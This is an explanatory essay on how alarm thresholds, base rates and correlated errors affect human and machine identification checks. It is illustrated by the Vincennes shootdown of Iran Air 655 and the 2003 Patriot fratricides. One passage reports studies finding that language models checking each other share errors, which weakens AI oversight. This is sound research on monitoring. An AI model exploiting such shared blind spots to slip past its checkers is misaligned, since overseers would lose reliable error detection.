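These rates depend on the detector's sensitivity and its threshold. Suppose the detector gives every object a score, and the scores of missiles and of harmless objects form two overlapping bell curves. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the peaks in standard deviations. The threshold is the score above which the detector reports a missile. With a d′ of 1 and a threshold midway between the peaks, the detector reports 69% of missiles and 31% of harmless objects. If the designer lowers the threshold by half a standard deviation, the figures rise to 84% and 50%. Better evidence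 can reduce both kinds of error, but moving the threshold reduces one only by increasing the other.

The best threshold depends on the costs of the errors and on the base rate, the share of all objects that are missiles. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the standard formula. If *p* is the base rate, the detector should report a missile when the evidence is at least β times as probable for a missile as for a harmless object:

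β = (1 − *p*)/*p* × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss)

If 2 objects in 102 are missiles and both errors are equally harmful, β is 50. If a miss is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm, β falls to 1.

### What a silent track is worth

Suppose that, over some period, 100 friendly aircraft return to a carrier and 2 missiles approach it. Missiles never answer IFF, but the system loses some replies from friendly aircraft.

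| Friendly replies lost | Silent friendly aircraft | Silent missiles | Chance that a silent track is a missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 2 | 2/4, or 50% |
| 30% | 30 | 2 | 2/32, or about 6% |

The screen shows a track and no reply in both cases. The operator doesn't know how often the equipment is losing replies, and neither did the watch team on the Gettysburg when the ship's IFF was not working. Knowing that rate can change the decision. If the captain must either fire or hold fire with no further check, a 50% chance that the track is hostile justifies firing whenever a miss is worse than a false alarm. A 6% chance justifies it only if a miss is more than 15 times as bad.

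An operator who is unsure about the receiver can allow for both possibilities. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it is losing 30% of replies and a 90% chance that it is losing 2%. On average, 4.8 of the 100 friendly aircraft will be silent, along with the 2 missiles, so a silent track has a 2/6.8, or 29%, chance of being a missile. That silence also raises the chance that the receiver is faulty from 10% to 47%. A crew that saw 32 silent tracks instead of 4 would probably suspect the receiver. A crew watching only one aircraft has no such count, but it could check the receiver by querying another aircraft that it already knows to be friendly.

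Low base rates also cause problems outside air defence. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, point out that collisions are so rare that even a sensitive collision alarm that rarely responds to harmless events will be false most of the times it sounds. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, write that well over half of the conflict alarms in some air traffic control systems may be false.

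### An alarm with a human monitor

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, applied signal detection theory to systems in which a machine monitors a process and raises an alarm, and a person then examines the data and confirms or rejects the alarm. Such systems are found in cockpits, automated factories and power stations. They modelled the machine and the person as two noisy channels whose errors are partly correlated. Designers usually set the alarm's threshold to give the best hit and false alarm rates for the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting is not the best for the machine and person together, because their combined performance depends heavily on how the person responds to alarms.

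Ideally, the person demands less evidence after an alarm and more when the alarm is silent. Meyer and Kuchar calculate the change for a person and an alarm that each have a d′ of 1, when a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm and signals are as common as non-signals. On a scale with the two peaks at −0.5 and +0.5, the person's best threshold with no alarm system is −0.69. With the system, it drops to −1.32 after an alarm and rises to +0.31 when the alarm is silent. The distance between these two thresholds depends only on the alarm's hit and false alarm rates. An operator who does not know those rates, like one who does not know how many IFF replies are going missing, cannot tell how far to move the threshold.

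Even an operator who adjusts perfectly may gain little. The pair in this example reaches a combined d′ of about 1.3 at best. With signals and non-signals equally common, a single detector of that quality would be right 74% of the time, compared with 69% for either partner alone. Pairing the same person with a machine whose d′ is 2 raises d′ only to 2.06, and accuracy from about 84% to 85%. Some of the possible gain is lost because the alarm reports only yes or no, and a track labelled "unknown" has the same drawback. If the alarm passed on its full score, two equal partners could reach 1.41.

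These figures are upper limits. Meyer and Kuchar find that a person and an alarm together can do worse than the better of the two alone if the person gives a poor alarm too much weight or overrules a good one too often. Experiments suggest that people often make both mistakes.

### When the second check repeats the first

A common response to such errors is to add another check. Suppose two officers each examine an identification before the ship fires, and either can stop the shot. Each misses 10% of wrong identifications. If their misses are independent, both will miss 1% of wrong identifications (10% of 10%). If they always miss the same ones, together they will miss 10%, the same as one officer alone.

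Nuclear safety analysts have a formula for the cases in between. It comes from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which a 1983 handbook set out for estimating human error in power plants. If *k* is the second person's own error rate and *a* is the degree of dependence, the chance that the second fails after the first has failed is *a* + (1 − *a*)*k*. With 10% misses each, the handbook's five levels give these results:

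| Dependence | Value of *a* | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0% | 1% |
| Low | 5% | 1.45% |
| Moderate | 14.3% | 2.3% |
| High | 50% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 100% | 10% |

The table illustrates how quickly the benefit disappears, but its intermediate values are guesses. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, note that the handbook documented no technical basis for them and that analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. They estimated *a* from the errors of student operators on a nuclear plant simulator and got values between 20% and 100% for eight pairs of actions. Each estimate rests on 12 to 16 trials with only one or two joint failures. The calculation also assumes that the second action would fail only once in a thousand attempts on its own, so an action that was merely difficult would look dependent. Dependence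 appeared weaker when the two actions used different areas of the display, which fits the naval cases.

On the cruiser, an operator might query a silent track a second time. If the system loses 2% of replies at random, on average only 0.04 of the 100 friendly aircraft will be silent twice, and the chance that a track silent both times is a missile rises from 50% to 98%. But if the transponder is broken, or the software keeps failing to attach its replies, the same two aircraft will be silent again and the chance will still be 50%. Because the operator sees two silences in either case, a better second check would be to ask the carrier which aircraft are still out, since a fault in the IFF equipment does not affect the answer.

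Elvers and Elrif (1997) tested the effect of shared information in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*. People monitored a system with an automated alarm while also doing a tracking task, and the alarm and the person saw separate, overlapping or dependent information. The more they depended on the same information, the less sensitive the pair became, and the alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks. Elvers and Elrif thought the more dependent conditions were probably closer to real life.

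The same difficulty arises when one language model checks another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures agreement between two models only on questions both get wrong, since accurate models often agree simply by being right. This agreement was substantially higher for more accurate models and for models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. A better checker may therefore catch fewer of the remaining errors than its accuracy suggests.

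Agreement between two models also gives no sign that anything needs checking. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), a study of 15 models, detects shared errors using pairs of complementary claims, which cannot both be true. If two models accept both claims in a pair, they must share an error, even if nobody knows which claim is false. The method works only on such pairs, and an ordinary summary of sensor data may not contain any.

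Pairing a model with a person can help if they make different mistakes. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) calculates how correlated their errors can be before the pair loses its advantage. In image-labelling tests, the limit was about 0.75 with two labels and about 0.25 with ten. The calculation assumes that all labels are equally common, which is far from true of missiles and returning fighters.

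Extra checks also produce more false alarms. If each officer wrongly stops 5% of justified shots, two independent officers will together stop almost 10%. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) therefore holds the false alarm rate fixed in its model of checking, since a checker who rejected everything would catch every error.

### Setting the two thresholds together

Another invented example shows why the machine's best threshold depends on what people do with its output. Again there are 100 friendly aircraft and 2 missiles, but software now scores each track and raises an alert when the score exceeds a threshold. At the strict setting it flags 90% of missiles and 5% of friendly aircraft. At the loose setting it flags 99% of missiles and 30% of friendly aircraft. Its sensitivity (how well it tells missiles from friendly aircraft) is roughly the same at both settings.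 Each friendly aircraft shot down counts as 1 unit of harm, and each missed missile counts as 20.

| What the crew does | Average cost, strict setting | Average cost, loose setting |
|---|---|---|
| Fires at every alert | 9.0 | 30.4 |
| Checks every alert by separate means, clearing 95% of friendly aircraft and 2% of missiles | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| Has time to check only 10 alerts and fires at the rest | 5.0 | 21.7 |

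A designer who tested the software alone would choose the strict setting. If an operator can check every alert, that choice nearly doubles the expected loss, because the operator can remove false alarms but never sees a missile the software fails to flag. But the loose setting produces about 32 alerts, and it is much worse if the operator has time to check only ten. Holding fire on the unchecked alerts would not help, since the crew would then miss most of the missiles.

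Researchers have found the same effect in image search. In *On Optimizing Human-Machine Task Assignments* (2015), software marked objects in pictures, and paid workers corrected the results. The threshold that was best for the software alone was no longer best with workers involved. When workers had more time, the best threshold made the software's initial output less accurate.

It is less clear how many false alarms people can tolerate. As Wickens and Colcombe summarise the 1985 analysis, a person with an alarm may outperform a person alone only when the alarm's false alarm rate is relatively low, since people start to ignore an alarm that is often wrong. In their own experiments, student pilots steered a cursor while watching for aircraft on a collision course. The pilots, however, detected conflicts more accurately and steered better when the alarm produced four false alarms for every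 miss than when it produced equal numbers of each. Roughly half of the aircraft in these tests were real conflicts, so the result supports a lower alarm threshold when real events are common. It is much weaker evidence about a crew that may see hundreds of alerts before its first missile.

The order of the detectors can matter too. Letting the better judge make the final decision is a reasonable default, but it is not always best. Papastavrou and Athans constructed a counterexample in *On Optimal Distributed Decision Architectures In A Hypothesis Testing Environment*. With equal base rates and costs, the pair erred 20% of the time when the better judge advised and 21.25% when the better judge decided. The gap is small, and changing the base rates or costs could reverse which order was better. For the ordinary bell curves used above, their calculations always favoured letting the better judge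 decide.

### Error rates that shift

All these calculations need error rates, which crews seldom know. A ship's crew could count the friendly replies the ship loses, because friendly aircraft return every day, but the ship will meet too few missiles for the crew to measure its hit rate in service. Civilian systems have similar gaps. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) sets a machine's thresholds to suit a limited budget for human review. It assumes that the reviewers are always right, and its test data had no verified answers for checking the reviewers or the machine.

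Workload changes error rates and can also make independent checks fail together. Suppose two officers each miss 10% of errors in calm periods and 40% in a rush, and rushes make up a fifth of the time. Each misses 16% on average, so multiplying the averages predicts that both will miss the same error 2.6% of the time. They will actually do so 4% of the time, even if neither influences the other, because both miss more errors during rushes.

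An enemy can change the rates on purpose. Jamming could increase the number of lost replies, and an attack timed to match the return of aircraft would change the base rate. Bryant and Smith (2009) warn in *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments* that hostile forces may also imitate civilians or friends. In their experiment, participants played an infantry soldier who had to shoot only enemies. When the appearance or behaviour of friendly figures became less predictable, participants could tell friend from foe just as well but required considerably more evidence before firing. A threshold measured in one exercise may therefore differ in the next.

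Some conclusions do not require exact rates. In the IFF example, a silent track is more likely to be a friend than a missile whenever lost friendly replies outnumber missiles, so a crew needs only a rough idea of which is more common.

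## What the recordings showed about USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

Investigators often have to rely on the memories of the people who made the mistake, but Rear Admiral Fogarty also had recordings when he investigated the Vincennes's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988. The cruiser's computers had taped the position, speed, altitude and IFF (identification friend or foe) replies of every track, second by second, along with most of the buttons that operators pressed. A naval laboratory in Virginia analysed the tapes, and Fogarty compared the results with the crew's testimony. The tapes and the testimony differed on the aircraft's transponder code, its altitude and whether it was climbing.

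### The last seven minutes

On the morning of 3 July, during the Iran-Iraq War, the cruiser Vincennes and the frigate Elmer Montgomery were near the Strait of Hormuz, where armed speedboats of Iran's Revolutionary Guard had been challenging merchant ships. At about 9:45 Iranian time, the Vincennes's helicopter crew reported that one of the boats had fired at them. Captain Will Rogers took the Vincennes towards the boats at high speed, and at 10:13 both American ships opened fire.

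Four minutes later, Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The Airbus A300 was 27 minutes late, and its route passed over the gun battle. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, and American commanders had warned their ships to expect attacks over the 4 July weekend.

The ranges, altitudes and speeds below come from the ship's recordings, as Fogarty reports them. Ranges are in nautical miles.

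| Time | Range | Altitude (feet) | Speed (knots) | On the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:18 | 44 | 2,500 | 232 | Several operators are following the new track |
| 10:19 | 40 | 4,000 | 303 | First radio warning |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 | 334 | An operator reports a military code and a possible F-14 |
| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 | 350 | The ship tells headquarters it intends to fire at 20 miles |
| 10:22 | 20 | 10,000 | 360 | Rogers holds fire |
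| 10:23 | 16 | 11,230 | 371 | Reports of descent reach Rogers late in this minute |
| 10:24 | 10 | 12,950 | 385 | Two missiles leave the ship |
| 10:24 | 8 | 13,500 | 383 | The first missile hits |

All 290 people on board the airliner died. In the minutes before the shootdown, Rogers was mostly watching the speedboats. At 10:20 a shell jammed in the forward gun, and the tactical action officer turned the ship hard at 30 knots to aim the other gun, which sent books and loose equipment falling from the desks in the combat information centre. Rogers relied for information about aircraft on the officer beside him, the force anti-air warfare coordinator, who was his chief adviser on air threats.

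### The tapes beside the testimony

| | Recorded | Reported or remembered by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Mode 3, code 6760, throughout | Mode 2, code 1100, which Iranian F-14s used; Mode 3, code 6675 |
| Vertical movement | Climbing until the missile hit | Descending during the approach |
| Altitude around launch | 12,950 feet | Between 6,000 and 10,000 feet |
| Speed | 385 knots at launch | 445 to 450 knots shortly before or during the engagement |
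| Course | Between 202 and 211 degrees | Veering into an attack position |
| Place in the airway | About 3.4 miles from the centreline, with 10 miles allowed on each side | Off the usual route for airliners |
| Answers to warnings | None | None |

Some of the crew's reports were true but weak evidence of an attack. The aircraft was accelerating, but it gained only 14 knots between 16 and 10 miles. Fogarty gives 350 to 370 knots as a normal climbing speed for an Airbus and 350 to 400 knots for an Iranian F-14 on patrol, so the aircraft's true speed did little to show which it was.

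The mistake about the airway probably began with the large screen in front of Rogers's adviser, which showed the airway as a single line slightly west of the true centreline. The line did not show the airway's width, so an aircraft could be well inside the airway and still look off course. Rogers had noticed that airliners usually kept to the centre, so he treated the deviation as suspicious. Anyone who knew the width could have corrected him, but Admiral Crowe, endorsing the report, thought the point peripheral because an attacker could also use an airway.

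It is also true that the airliner did not answer the warnings. Fogarty counted nine, five of them on a military distress frequency. Those on the civilian distress frequency mostly addressed an "unknown" or "unidentified" aircraft by its course, speed and position. He judged these ambiguous because a pilot could not be sure which aircraft the ship meant. The UN's civil aviation organisation found that only one challenge was specifically coded for the airliner, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body's Ruling on Airbus Downing*. This was probably the one from the frigate Sides, which included code 6760. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to the distress frequency because he was busy with take-off and air traffic control. An airliner could therefore easily have stayed silent, just as a friendly aircraft can fail to answer IFF.

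### From a stray reply to an F-14

The belief that the aircraft was an F-14 is the easiest to trace to its origin. The identification supervisor selected the airliner on his console as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, while his IFF unit continued to accept replies from the area of the airfield. Layers of air near the sea were carrying radar and radio signals unusually far that morning. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the Mode 2 reply, but he could not establish which one. The ship's main computer never attached that reply to the airliner's track.

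The supervisor announced a possible F-14 over the voice circuits at 10:20. Within about a minute, another crew member had tagged the track as an F-14 on the large screens, and Rogers's adviser had told headquarters that an Iranian F-14 was approaching. Both left out "possible", although no further evidence had come in. The task force commander agreed that the ship could fire but told the crew to warn the aircraft first.

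Some testimony suggests that the error began earlier. Three crew members, including the adviser, remembered hearing about an F-4 or F-14 at around 10:17, before the supervisor's announcement. If they were right, the military code confirmed an existing suspicion. But the report may have come later than they remembered, since Fogarty's team had to estimate the times of some events.

The crew had several chances to recover:

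- The tactical information coordinator queried the aircraft again after the F-14 report and received only Mode 3. This did not rule out a fighter, because Iranian military aircraft also used Mode 3, but it should have raised doubts about the Mode 2 reply.
- Crew members checked a schedule of commercial flights and missed Flight 655. The Naval History and Heritage Command partly blames the darkness in the room, the time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the late departure.
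- At about 10:21, an officer who had seen the aircraft slowly climbing jumped up and told Rogers and the adviser that it might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge the report.

Rogers did consider one piece of contrary evidence. He held fire at 20 miles because the ship had not detected a fighter's radar, although he knew an F-14 could fly with its radar off.

Crowe argued that the mistaken F-14 report did not matter because an operator had already labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast, and Rogers would have had to treat an unidentified aircraft on that course the same way. That may be true of Rogers, but the task force commander had no data of his own on the aircraft. The F-14 identification was one of his reasons for agreeing that the ship could fire, and nobody can say what he would have ordered if the crew had reported an unknown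 aircraft.

### Why people reported a descent

According to Fogarty, Rogers received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. The tactical information coordinator then began to report that it was descending. Crowe estimated that 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first such report and the decision to fire. The coordinator spoke in every gap on the voice circuit because he feared the officers would forget the aircraft during the gun battle. Witnesses said he was yelling by the end.

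The adviser passed the reports on to Rogers without checking the altitude on the console in front of him. General George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry as head of US Central Command, considered this a serious failure. The adviser said that he had worked with these men, knew them to be reliable and "had no reason to doubt them".

Fogarty offered two explanations for the coordinator's mistake. The coordinator might have misread his console and confused range with altitude, or he might have announced only ranges, which listeners took for altitudes. Someone who heard "twelve, eleven, ten" without units could think an aircraft was descending from 12,000 to 10,000 feet when it was only getting closer.

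Neither explanation accounted for all the testimony, and Fogarty asked Navy medical specialists for advice. Drawing on their conclusions, he suggested that the coordinator had shown "scenario fulfillment", meaning that he had become convinced the aircraft was an F-14 and unconsciously distorted the evidence to fit that belief. Fogarty wrote only that stress, fixation on a task and unconscious distortion "may have played a major role".

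That caution did not last. *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (Roberts, 1992) compared the inquiries into the case and traced how a speculation came to be treated as a finding. In October 1988, psychologists who had read the official report told Congress that failures of judgement under stress had "clearly contributed" to the shooting. Congress then authorised a research programme on decisions under stress, and its researchers cited the Vincennes as an example of the problem.

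Roberts also quotes a passage from the medical team's report that casts doubt on scenario fulfilment, calling it "highly implausible" that five or more people watching displays would share the same misperception. The passage comes from a book by Rogers, who had an interest in defending his crew. The team's argument also depends on each person having read the altitude independently rather than repeating one man's misreading, and Crowe could not establish that they had.

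Some of the matching testimony may also describe a later moment. The air control supervisor remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet and 6 miles from the ship. Fogarty found this altitude on the tapes, but 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the airliner was falling into the sea. Other crew members remembered 7,700 or 7,800 feet at or before the launch, and they may have made the same mistake about the time. This would explain why their memories were so alike, but not why anyone reported a descent before Rogers fired.

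### How 4474 came to mean another aircraft

Rogers gave a different explanation, which depends on the airliner's change of track number from 4474 to 4131. Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a master's thesis that draws on interviews with him, describes the sequence:

1. The Vincennes numbered the airliner 4474. The frigate Sides, which shared tracks with it by data link, reported the same aircraft as 4130. After dropping off the link and rejoining, Sides reported it as 4131.
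2. The Aegis computer recognised that both ships were tracking one aircraft. It kept 4131 and released 4474 without alerting the operators.
3. The destroyer Spruance gave the number 4474 to an American A-6 attack aircraft over the Gulf of Oman. A British ship, HMS Manchester, brought that track into the link that the Vincennes was using.
4. When the airliner was about 20 miles away, Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?" An operator typed in the number instead of selecting the airliner's symbol on the screen. He answered that the aircraft was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots.

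The answer correctly described the A-6. The Naval History and Heritage Command accepts this explanation, and the tapes support part of it. At 10:22 an operator selected track 4474 for five seconds. The aircraft was then 110 miles from the ship at 11,900 feet, flying at 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered the approaching aircraft's speed as 445 and 450 knots. The airliner never exceeded 385 knots in the recorded data, so those figures plausibly came from the A-6.

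On this account, the error began when the computer released the track number without alerting anyone. It spread because the spoken answer gave an altitude and a speed but no position. The operator's display would have shown the range, and a contact 110 miles away could not have been the aircraft that worried Rogers. The tactical information coordinator later recalled noticing the change to 4131 when the airliner was more than 30 miles away, but it is unclear whether he told anyone.

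Fogarty denied that a track crossover had occurred, arguing that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. But Rogers's explanation requires only that the number 4474 belonged first to one aircraft and then to another, and Fogarty's own timeline shows that it did.

Dotterway goes further and concludes that eight crew members were probably seeing data from the A-6. Her statistical argument is weak. She plotted 18 remembered altitudes against time and found a modest downward trend, with a correlation of −0.49. She then removed most of the entries that roughly agreed with the tapes, along with two that seemed out of place, which strengthened the correlation to −0.84. Discarding roughly accurate memories makes the rest look more consistent whatever caused the errors. Confused memories of the airliner's fall could produce a similar pattern.

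The timing is also a problem for this explanation. Track 4474 disappeared from the ship's system 40 seconds after the operator selected it at 10:22. According to Fogarty and Crowe, Rogers received the first reports of a descent after about 10:23:45. By then, nobody could still have been reading the A-6's altitude from that track. The change of number may therefore explain one wrong answer to Rogers, which may have led others to expect a descent, but the change does not explain the coordinator's continuing reports. *The Vicennes incident*, a later paper on the case, also treats the swapped numbers as only one possible explanation.

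### What USS Sides held

The frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, was also tracking the airliner. At about 10:21, two of its crew judged the aircraft to be a "Haj" flight, a nickname for the regular Iran Air service. They remembered telling the ship's tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. Another witness described growing excitement in the room, with people yelling that the aircraft was commercial.

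The ship's captain, Commander David Carlson, noted an altitude of 11,000 feet, decided that the aircraft was not a threat, and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol aircraft. The Naval History and Heritage Command credits him with recognising an airliner, but Fogarty's evidence is less clear. Fogarty lists the F-14's capability against ships among the reasons for Carlson's judgement, and that mattered only if the aircraft might be an F-14. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study*, Carlson learned only minutes after the shooting that his own specialists had recognised the civilian transponder. He may therefore have decided that the aircraft was harmless without identifying it as an airliner.

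The Naval History and Heritage Command reports that Carlson did not send his assessment to the Vincennes because he assumed its Aegis radar gave Rogers a better picture. The technician on the Greeneville similarly trusted his captain's confidence over his own calculation. Two chances to catch the error were missed, because his own crew's identification of the aircraft apparently did not reach Carlson and he did not tell Rogers that he judged it no threat.

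The Sides crew's memories were not especially accurate either. Their tactical action officer recalled an altitude of about 10,000 feet and a speed of about 400 knots for a moment when the Vincennes tapes show 2,500 feet and 232 knots. Crew members also gave several versions of the transponder code. Both crews therefore recalled numbers poorly, although the Vincennes crew's mistakes included a descent that never happened.

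### Whether the machine worked

Fogarty called Aegis's performance excellent and said Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. When parts of the report leaked in August 1988, Time wrote that some people in Washington suspected the Navy of blaming the crew to protect Aegis, which its carrier groups depended on for defence.

The tapes support Fogarty on the radar, which measured the airliner's climb correctly. They do not show that the whole system presented the information well. Aegis worked as designed, but the design made some of the crew's mistakes more likely. The computer could reassign a track number that people were still using. Fogarty himself asked the Navy to consider displaying altitude on the large screens and making the IFF unit follow the selected aircraft, and Crowe wanted the screens to show whether a contact was ascending or descending.

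Rochlin (1990), in *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes*, treats the crew and its equipment as one system and judges that it failed, because it destroyed an airliner. He compares the Navy's satisfaction with its hardware to saying that an operation succeeded but the patient died. He explains the failure by distinguishing control from management. An organisation controls events when it has a reliable model of them and can keep them on the expected course, and it manages them when it accepts that it does not fully understand the situation and keeps revising its interpretation.

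Rochlin thought the Vincennes crew had trained to control an elaborate missile system against a threat and had little practice in looking for other explanations. He had watched tactical action officers on aircraft carriers combine information from many sources into one picture, but he argued that this officer had become just another source of information on the Vincennes. He also rejected stress as an excuse because, he said, confusion is normal in battle and a ship that cannot cope with it has failed as a weapon.

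That standard is sensible for judging a warship, but it does not show that stress played no part. The contrast with Sides also does not prove that simpler equipment led to better judgement. Rochlin says the two ships faced "precisely the same circumstances", but Sides was not fighting speedboats, and the aircraft was not flying towards it.

The way Rogers had arranged his watch is stronger evidence for an organisational cause. For operations in the Persian Gulf, he moved his best air defence officer to the seat beside him as an adviser. A less experienced officer became the ship's own anti-air warfare coordinator and came to act largely as a console operator. The tactical information coordinator thought this officer weak and took over some of his role. Rogers's adviser also had to report both the air and surface battles to headquarters by radio. In Crist's view, the arrangement removed a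 second check on reports from the air operators. A better display might not have helped much if nobody senior had time to look at it.

### What the reconstruction cannot settle

The public heard the crew's mistaken account before investigators had analysed the tapes. Crowe initially said that the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles per hour, outside the normal air corridor, and that electronic signals indicated an F-14. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared each statement with a contrary finding in Fogarty's report.

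Crowe's figures closely resemble those of the Vincennes crew, who reported that evening that the aircraft had been descending through 7,800 feet at 445 knots (about 512 miles per hour) and had sent the military code. By then, headquarters had noted that Flight 655 was overdue in Dubai. Crowe also said the ship had been in international waters. The Naval History and Heritage Command says it was in Iranian waters, a fact that officials at first removed from the public version of the report.

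The tapes also have gaps. Investigators could not recover what Rogers, his adviser or the tactical action officer had selected on their consoles, and Roberts notes that the ship did not record its internal voice circuits. The finding that Rogers heard correct altitudes until the last half-minute therefore rests on testimony, as does his account of asking about track 4474. The recordings show that the airliner was climbing, but not exactly when someone first told Rogers that it was descending.

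The climb is easier to see in the table than it was for an operator, who saw one reading at a time between other tasks. Crist wrote that a quick look at the adviser's console would immediately have shown the altitude increasing. A single look would have shown about 12,000 feet, enough to contradict a report of 7,800, but the adviser would have needed to compare at least two readings to see that the aircraft was climbing.

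The official reviewers disagreed about how much the false reports of descent mattered. Crowe thought they were unlikely to have been decisive, whereas Crist thought they might have been pivotal. Rogers had been prepared to fire at 20 miles, before the descent reports that Fogarty describes, which supports Crowe's view. But he then waited, so he was not yet certain, and a correct altitude might still have influenced him, though no recording can show what he would have done with it.

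The conclusions of a reconstruction also depend on when it starts. Fogarty examined the gun battle, but mainly as a source of pressure on a captain who had less than four minutes to judge the aircraft. Rochlin objected that the inquiry concentrated on whether Rogers was justified in firing and paid too little attention to how the situation had arisen. Carlson later wrote that restraint was not a strength of the Vincennes, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*. Earlier on the morning of the shooting, a superior had countermanded Rogers's move towards the strait. After the helicopter crew reported gunfire, Rogers turned back and followed the speedboats into Iranian waters, contrary to standing orders. Starting the account half an hour before take-off, rather than at take-off, raises the question of how far Rogers had created the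 shortage of time he then had to cope with.

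## Inquiries into land-based air defence, from Patriot in 2003 to Flight PS752 in 2020

On the Vincennes, the crew reported a false altitude for the airliner although the ship's computers held the correct one. Fifteen years later, during the American-led invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot missile system itself gave its crews false information, identifying two friendly aircraft as enemy missiles. The crews shot down a British Tornado on the night of 22 March 2003 and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen.

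### What a Patriot crew supervises

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station on a truck. According to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), its computers calculate each object's altitude, speed and trajectory, then use these to classify it as an aircraft or a missile. For a missile, they also identify the type and predict where it will land. Two soldiers in the control station see the result as a symbol on a screen. Several batteries report to a battalion command post.

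A tactical ballistic missile is a short-range rocket that falls on its target along a predictable arc. An anti-radiation missile homes in on a radar's transmissions, so a radar crew that sees one approaching has reason to think they are the target.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes the system's two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system will not fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. These modes correspond roughly to neighbouring steps on a ten-step scale of automation reproduced in *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005). The practical difference is large, because if an operator is confused or too slow, the system holds fire in semi-automatic mode but fires in automatic mode.

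Patriot's designers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where the sky is more crowded and objects are easier to confuse. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it officially instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to direct each step of an engagement, so crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley thinks the apparent success of those engagements made the Army complacent.

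In 2003, Patriot crews were assigned to stop ballistic missiles and could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, but they had no general task of shooting down aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted 9 engagements of Iraqi missiles amid about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. It judged the system's largely automatic operation suitable for a heavy missile attack but poorly suited to those conditions.

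The threshold formula from signal detection theory gives a rough idea of the mismatch. Suppose missing a missile is 100 times as harmful as shooting down a friendly aircraft. With 9 missiles and 41,000 friendly flights, the system should report a missile only if the evidence is at least 46 times as probable for a missile as for an aircraft. With equal numbers of each, it should report a missile even when the evidence favours an aircraft. Flight numbers only roughly represent the tracks that any one battery saw, but criteria that suit a mass attack are clearly too loose when almost all aircraft are friendly.

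### A Tornado on its way home

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to an air base in Kuwait. It had just begun to descend when a Patriot battery's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew queried the track with IFF, received no answer and fired. The Royal Air Force inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that every safeguard that might have identified the aircraft had failed or was missing.

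| Safeguard | Why it did not help |
|---|---|
| Classification by flight path | The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado's descent met them |
| Mode 4, the encrypted IFF | The battery's equipment worked, but the aircraft's had a fault, probably in its power supply |
| Mode 1, an unencrypted IFF code that all coalition aircraft used | The battery had not loaded the codes |
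| The wider air picture | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio |
| A warning in the cockpit | Some power failures in the IFF equipment might not trigger one |
| The route home | The planners had not taken the positions of the Patriot batteries into account |

Some of these safeguards depended on the same equipment. If the power failure disabled the whole transponder, the aircraft would not have replied in Mode 1 even with the codes loaded. The inquiry nevertheless concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely. A better link to headquarters would have been a more independent check, because controllers could have known that two Tornados were due back even if a transponder had failed.

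The transponder fault may also have been present for hours. Ground crew tested Mode 4 successfully before the engines started, and the navigator later checked that the switches were set correctly. Yet the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any IFF query during the mission. The senior officer who reviewed the inquiry recommended that a controller query every aircraft after take-off and confirm the reply. This would test the signal itself, which the navigator could not check.

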